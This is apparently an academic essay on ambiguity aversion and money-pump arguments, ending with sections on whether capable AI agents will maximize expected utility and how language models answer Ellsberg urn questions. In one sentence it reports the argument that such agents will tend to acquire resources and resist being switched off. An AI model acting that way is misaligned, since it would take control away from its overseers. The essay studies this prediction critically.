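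In one of their examples, an agent would pay to avoid information. Under the capacity used earlier for the three-colour urn, bet III (red or yellow) is worth $50 and bet IV (black or yellow) about $67. The agent can choose between them now or after learning whether the ball is yellow. Both bets win if it is yellow; otherwise bet III wins on red and bet IV on black. The core of the capacity runs from 15 to 45 black balls, so once yellow is ruled out, the chance of red is at least 0.4 and the chance of black at least 1/3. The agent would then choose bet III, which it now thinks is the worse bet. It therefore prefers to choose now, and would pay up to about $17 to avoid learning first whether the ball is yellow.

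In their other main example, the agent can stick to its plans. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will bet on either red or black for a $100 prize. Beforehand, it can spend $30 to add a $100 prize on yellow. If it doesn't, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth about $33. If it does, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth about $67 minus the $30. So it spends the $30 and bets on black when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Had it not spent the money, it would have bet on red after the same news. By then the $30 can't be recovered, and the remaining prizes are the same whether or not the agent spent it, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the agent is letting an irrelevant sunk cost affect its decision.

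Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that the cost does not cause this result. The same result occurs if the yellow prize is free, because the cost only determines which plan is best at the start. The later choice depends on a prize the agent can no longer win.

He also denied that the agent dislikes information. The agent pays to choose early because this commits it to a choice, even though it then knows less. If it could commit to a complete plan, it would be indifferent between taking bet IV now and taking it after the news. More generally, information can't hurt an agent that can commit, since the agent can always plan to ignore what it learns.

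Siniscalchi varied the example to make the information useful. Suppose that without the news the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", worth $50, or on black alone, worth about $17. With the news, it can plan to take the yellow prize if the ball is yellow and bet on black otherwise. This plan amounts to bet IV and is worth about $67, so the news is worth about $17 to an agent that can commit. An agent that can't commit will bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, so it expects only the $50 it could have had without the news, and the news is worth nothing to it.

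Both examples rest on a known result that gives the reply its title. Consequentialism here means that only outcomes and events that are still possible affect a later choice. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus Savage's updating rule. A theory can therefore keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full generality about attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

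This makes the agent's behaviour intelligible, but I would not call it a full answer to the money pump.

 

It makes sense for an agent to pay to commit to its current plan if it expects to want to abandon that plan later, but an expected-utility maximizer never has this conflict, so it doesn't need to pay.

### Ways out and their costs

Suppose the agent in the ticket example can bind itself before anything happens. It then compares whole plans by its initial preferences. Paying the extra $1 leaves it with $48, always swapping is worth $40, and keeping the known-red ticket whatever the news is worth $49. So it refuses to pay and keeps its ticket. (It can do slightly better by planning to swap only if the draws match, since unknown-red then wins on the same draws and carries no charge.) An agent without any means of binding itself has four options:

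| Approach | What it gives up | Result in the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated planning | Dynamic consistency | Pays $1 to avoid the news |
| Updating to fit the plan | Consequentialism | Keeps known-red after a mismatch |
| Resolute choice | Choosing by present preferences alone | Keeps known-red after a mismatch |
| Restricting ambiguity | Some ambiguity-averse preferences | No preference for known-red to exploit |

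Siniscalchi develops sophisticated planning, which allows any attitude to ambiguity and keeps the agent from choosing dominated plans through lack of foresight. But the 2026 pump targets this kind of agent.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff drop consequentialism instead. Their agent updates its beliefs so that its original plan still looks best. Under the version of their rule that Siniscalchi discusses, an agent told of a mismatch in the ticket example discards every composition of the unknown urn with 50 or more red balls. The known-red ticket then looks better, and the agent keeps it. But a mismatch has probability 1/2 whatever the unknown urn contains, so the news is no evidence against the compositions the agent discards.

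Siniscalchi has a similar objection. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, at most 30 are black, and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow and bets $1 on red or black. Under the rule, if yellow would have paid nothing, the agent considers every possible composition of the urn. If yellow would have paid $1 and the agent had planned to bet on black, it considers only an even split of red and black, which leaves no ambiguity. But the agent has the same information in both cases, and Ellsberg defined ambiguity as a matter of information.

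A resolute agent leaves its beliefs alone and carries out the plan it chose, even if it would now choose differently. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have all appealed to resolute choice. It blocks the pump because Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent follows its preferences at each step. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that a resolute agent must remember its past decisions if they are to guide its present one, whereas an expected-utility maximizer that updates in the standard way avoids sure losses even if it forgets them. They also raise Peter Hammond's argument that an agent that cares about its past choices could build that concern into its preferences over outcomes. Hammond has further arguments from there to expected utility.

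Epstein and Martin Schneider keep consequentialism and limit both dynamic consistency and the kinds of ambiguity an agent may perceive. Siniscalchi reports that this approach is the most popular in applications. Its drawback is that the agent avoids the pump by giving up the preference that Ellsberg's example was meant to defend. In the ticket example, if the agent will be indifferent between known-red and unknown-red after either piece of news, and must be consistent over time, it has to be indifferent between them now.

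### Does the pump show irrationality?

Whether ambiguity-averse agents can be exploited depends largely on whether outcomes that are no longer possible may affect a choice. Elga and Gustafsson defend Learning Elimination, which says they may not, using a lottery over the numbers 1 to 500. Once you learn that the winning number is 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those numbers. They stress that this principle is distinct from the sure-thing principle. It concerns preferences after learning something, and many theories that reject the sure-thing principle are compatible with it.

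Someone who rejects consequentialism can reply that the lottery example ignores plans. The agent chose known-red because that ticket won on half of all draws whatever the other urn contained. This reason depends on the ticket's payoffs in all four states, and the agent may see no reason to forget it when two states are ruled out. But the agent must then treat identical remaining prospects differently because of what might have happened, which many people find harder to accept than ambiguity aversion itself.

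The other dispute is about whether exploitability is a sign of irrationality. Elga and Gustafsson's conclusion is conditional on the assumption that it is. They add that a full argument would have to show that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity escape money pumps, and answer the many existing objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. The inference doesn't require any actual bookies. The agent in the example prefers the ticket it started with to the same ticket minus a dollar, but ends up with the latter through its own choices.

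Still, people who throw away their cigarettes also give something up to restrain their later selves, and they seem prudent. According to Siniscalchi, Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because a craving is a physical fact, whereas a person can revise a way of handling uncertainty that turns out badly. Siniscalchi answers that preferences that have survived reflection are as much a fact about the agent as a craving is. On that view, rationality requires only that the agent manage the conflict with its later self well.

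Money pumps also give little indication of how much an agent would lose in ordinary circumstances. Peden and colleagues compared agents in a simulated betting game on a coin of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent saw four more tosses and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at odds that varied at random. One agent, Stan, began with a single flat distribution over the possible biases and maximized its expected payoff. Others used sets of distributions. Stan did at least as well as every rival tested, matching the agents with sets when the coin was fair or moderately biased and beating them when it landed on one side 90% of the time.

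Suppose such a coin has landed heads on eight of nine tosses, and a bet that pays 1 on heads costs 0.7. Stan puts the chance of heads at about 0.82 and bets on heads. The agent with a set of distributions has narrowed the chance only to between 0.08 and 0.98, and bets on tails.

This is weak evidence against ambiguity aversion as such. The agents in these runs leaned towards optimism, giving three quarters of the weight to the best case and one quarter to the worst. Peden and colleagues chose that rule because it had done best in earlier work among the rules for sets of distributions, and they report that Stan outperforms agents with such sets overall, whatever rule those agents use. Much of the gap comes from the starting set, whose extreme distributions are equivalent to having already seen 100 tosses, 99 of them landing on the same side. An agent with a narrower or more flexible set would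 learn faster, but Peden and colleagues argue that such a set would represent the agent's initial ignorance less faithfully.

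## The prediction that capable AI agents will maximize expected utility

Elga and Gustafsson's money pump bears on what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have used similar reasoning to forecast how AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro did so in 2007, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, where he tried to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of exploitable weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky later helped to make this kind of argument, now known as the coherence argument, familiar in the field. It runs as follows:

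1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Such a strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than another strategy it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

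People who accept the conclusion often go on to argue that such agents will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

A successful money pump argument shows that certain preferences are a mistake by the agent's own standards. Predicting that capable agents will maximize expected utility also requires a reason to think they will stop making this mistake. A system that can rewrite itself might repair its weaknesses, and training that rewards good results might remove them. But neither process is likely to remove a weakness that never harms the agent in practice. The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to rationality, for example if developers program a system to calculate expected values.

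### Two gaps in the first premise

Nobody has proved premise 1, though people often cite it as a theorem. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms about preferences and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Money pump arguments link preferences to dominated strategies only with assumptions about how the agent plans and chooses, and a critic can reject those assumptions.

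One gap in Omohundro's derivation is that it overlooks completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent owns a painting and cannot rank it against a manuscript. The agent is not indifferent, because adding $10 to either one would not make it prefer that one. It might swap the painting for the manuscript, then pay $10 to swap back. It would be $10 poorer, but its preferences would not have forced it to make the second swap.

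This agent can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and plans for them, the policy never makes it act against a preference. That could happen only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and the agent would have foreseen this and avoided the choices that led there. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without the complete preferences that expected utility requires.

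CEU challenges the prediction in a different way, because its agents have complete, transitive and continuous preferences and violate only independence. Arguing that capable agents will come to rank everything might answer the painting example, but it does not rule out CEU.

The protective policy does not help a CEU agent, though, because it works by choosing among options that the agent's preferences leave open. In the 2026 money pump, the agent strictly prefers the later swap when it is offered, because the ticket it holds carries a charge. To refuse, the agent must act against that preference or have committed beforehand to refusing.

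A capable agent that foresees the pump could still satisfy premise 2 in two ways. It could become an expected-utility maximizer, or it could keep its attitude to ambiguity and commit to its plan. Commitment may be easier for software than for people, if the agent can change the code that determines its later choice.

### The complete class theorem

A result Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s suggests that an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will look like an expected-utility maximizer. In a decision problem with finitely many states and plans, each plan has an expected utility in each state, so one can plot the plan as a point with one coordinate per state. If the agent can randomize among the plans, its options fill in the space between these points and form a convex shape.

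The point for an undominated plan lies on the upper edge of this shape, where a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting into it. The tilt of the surface gives each state a weight of zero or more. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are a probability distribution under which no available plan has a higher expected utility than the undominated one. This argument is the core of the complete class theorem, which Christoph Kuzmics applied in 2017 to agents who face ambiguity.

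However, the distribution depends on the decision problem. Suppose that in the three-colour urn, with the capacity used earlier and utility linear in money, the agent can pay $1 to swap bet II (black) for bet I (red), or $1 to swap bet III (red or yellow) for bet IV (black or yellow).

- If it holds only bet II, it pays for the swap. An expected-utility maximizer would do the same if it gave black a probability below about 0.323.
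- If it holds only bet III, it again pays. An expected-utility maximizer would do this if it gave black a probability above about 0.343.
- If it holds both bets on the same draw, it pays for neither swap. Bets II and III together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do bets I and IV. An expected-utility maximizer that gave black a probability of 1/3 would also refuse.

Each response is undominated and fits some probability distribution, but no single distribution fits all three. An observer who saw the first response and concluded that the agent thought black unlikely would predict the second one incorrectly.

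So the theorem supports the prediction for an agent that treats everything it will ever face as one decision problem. Even then, we may not be able to use the probability distribution that fits its plan to predict what it would have done if it had expected different offers. Much of the predictive value of expected utility comes from using the same probabilities in new situations, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will fit the agent's choices there.

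### Is ambiguity aversion a good form of caution?

Defenders of expected utility also reply that a Bayesian agent can imitate an ambiguity-averse one. Suppose an agent believes that an adversary will fill Ellsberg's urn after seeing its bet. If it bets on black, it expects an urn with no black balls, and if it bets on red or yellow, it expects one with no yellow balls. It therefore prefers I to II and IV to III while maximizing expected utility.

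This kind of suspicion is often sensible, since people who offer bets may know something you don't. But it is odd when the urn was sealed before anyone mentioned a bet. Explaining choices this way also weakens the prediction that capable agents will maximize expected utility, because the prediction rules out very little if we can add an adversary to an agent's beliefs whenever its choices don't fit.

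A more direct criticism is that MEU makes an agent cautious about the wrong thing, unknown odds rather than large losses. An MEU agent whose utility is linear in money will accept a 99% chance of losing $1,000 if the odds are known and the remaining 1% offers a large enough prize. The same is true of a CEU agent. But an expected-utility maximizer with linear utility also takes this gamble, and a concave utility function would make any of the three more cautious.

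Another example is more damaging to MEU. A tennis match has finished, and an agent knows that one player was far better than the other but not which one. A bookmaker offers to return $1 billion on a $1 stake if the agent names the winner. If the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 that a given player won, the worst case for a bet on either player is a certain loss of $1, so it refuses both bets, which looks absurd.

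A CEU agent with a capacity of 0.4 for each player values the bet at about $400 million and takes it. On a $1 stake, this agent requires a return of more than $2.50, while an expected-utility maximizer that gives each player an even chance requires more than $2. The absurdity comes from the extreme set of probabilities. Even the extreme agent could avoid this result by tossing a fair coin to choose which player to bet on, because its chance of winning would then be 1/2 whoever had won the match.

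One objection does apply to CEU with a mild capacity. The agent has to treat some of its uncertainty as ambiguous and some as ordinary risk, and the theory has no rule for deciding which is which. This looks easy with Ellsberg's urns because he stated which odds were known. An expected-utility maximizer doesn't have to make this distinction, though it still has to choose a probability for John's heart disease.

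### Designing agents with sets of distributions

Some AI researchers have deliberately adopted worst-case reasoning. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for environments too complex for an agent to model in full. A Bayesian learner usually needs the true environment, or something close to it, to be among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered digit in a sequence is 0 and place no limits on the others. The agent then picks the policy that does best in the worst case.

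Infra-Bayesian agents also update in an unusual way, by keeping track of what their plan would have earned in the cases that new information rules out. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example, an infra-Bayesian agent that has bought the prize on yellow still counts that prize after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so it bets on black as planned. Without that prize to count, it bets on red.

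Kosoy and Appel's agents thus gain dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how much agents with hypotheses of this kind can lose while learning. This work shows that people can have engineering reasons to build agents that don't use a single probability distribution, though it doesn't show that capable agents will reason this way.

### What people do

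People are the most capable agents whose choices under ambiguity anyone has studied closely, and their choices vary a great deal. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. Each choice was how to divide a budget among three assets whose prices varied. Exactly one asset would pay out. The first had a known 1/3 chance of being that asset, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A person could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two assets with unknown chances.

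Dembo and colleagues tested a "kinked" model, which covers CEU and several related theories in this setting. It values a portfolio at

⅔ × α × u(lower uncertain payoff) + ⅓ × u(payoff with known odds) + ⅔ × (1 − α) × u(higher uncertain payoff),

where α measures ambiguity aversion. At α = 1/2 this is expected utility with equal odds. At α = 3/4 it gives the capacity used earlier for the urn.

They scored how well each model fitted each person's choices, without assuming a particular utility function. A score of 0.9 means the choices fit the model if the person is allowed to waste up to 10% of each budget.

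| Model | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal odds | 28.6% |
| Kinked model | 39.6% |
| Any sensible preference based on equal odds | 44.8% |
| The better of the last two for each person | 50.0% |
| Upper limit for models with several distributions | 68.2% |

The third row includes people who believe the odds are equal but don't use those odds to average utilities. The kinked model fitted better than this alternative for 42.9% of people, the alternative fitted better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest. For one person, who held nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets almost every time, the score rose from 0.66 under expected utility to 0.85 under the kinked model.

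More flexible models always fit at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who believed in equal odds but made random errors. Allowing several distributions improved the fit more for real people than for simulated ones, which suggests that some of the ambiguity aversion is genuine. The aversion was usually mild, with most people's best-fitting α close to 1/2 and nearly everyone's below 0.65.

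Of the 154 people, 134 made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other. Dembo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of completeness, but some contradictions may be slips, since most people came close to maximizing some utility function.

The method of payment may also have made people look less ambiguity-averse. The experiment paid for one of the 50 rounds, chosen at random, so a person who treated all the rounds as a single problem could use the random draw as a hedge. In a separate experiment with Ellsberg's urns, Baillon, Halevy and Li found that paying this way roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues expect a smaller effect in the investment task, where people saw the budgets one at a time and could not easily coordinate their choices.

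### What language models do

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, put an urn question to models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. In one version, the first urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. The model had to choose an urn to draw from, and a red ball won $30. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

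In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put Ellsberg's two-urn questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. The questions offer a choice between the urns, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. Every answer matched the usual human pattern of preferring the urn with the known mix of colors.

These results are compatible with expected utility, although they look like strong ambiguity aversion. An agent that thinks the unknown urn probably contains more black balls than red will always choose the known urn when the prize is on red. Asking about both colours, as Bini and colleagues did, rules out such an agent, but not one that considers the urns equally good and always breaks ties in favour of the known one. Elga and Gustafsson's pump doesn't work on an agent that breaks ties this way.

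A better test would let the model choose its own colour and offer it a bet that pays $30 on the known urn or $33 on the unknown one. An expected-utility maximizer must give at least one colour in the unknown urn a probability of at least 1/2, so if it cares only about the money and prefers more to less, it should take the $33 bet. A model that reliably gave up the extra $3 would show a real preference for known odds, provided that it understood the question and didn't suspect a trick. Experiments with people already collect data of this kind. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), for example, records how much people stake as well as which option they choose.

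Standard tests of rationality can miss ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues found that models complied better with the axioms of expected utility when they reasoned before answering. But they tested independence using lotteries with stated odds, and told the model to maximize its money. A CEU agent would pass this test, because it maximizes expected utility when the odds are known. With reasoning switched on, the smallest Qwen3 model closely followed expected value when the odds were stated, but still favoured an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds, as an ambiguity-averse CEU agent would.

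The statistical model can also keep a study from detecting ambiguity aversion. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked expected utility in insurance and urn problems. Helzner points out that this method cannot test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the agent values options by their expected utility and chooses with some noise.

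The results of Bini and colleagues don't support a simple trend towards expected utility. On six questions about preferences, newer large models gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility, about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors. On ten questions about beliefs, the newer models gave rational answers about 41 points more often. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while greater scale improves their statistical judgement. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility reduced human-like answers to the preference questions by only about 4 points.

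Projecting this trend onto much more capable agents would be a mistake. The models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024, and the money was imaginary. Ellsberg's urns are also in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating the famous answer. Above all, the coherence argument depends on pressure to stop wasting resources, and a single question about an urn doesn't create that pressure. A better test would give AI agents of increasing ability a real budget and a series of offers like those in the money pump. The agents might pay to avoid information, stick to their original plans, or stop preferring known odds, and only the last would support the prediction.
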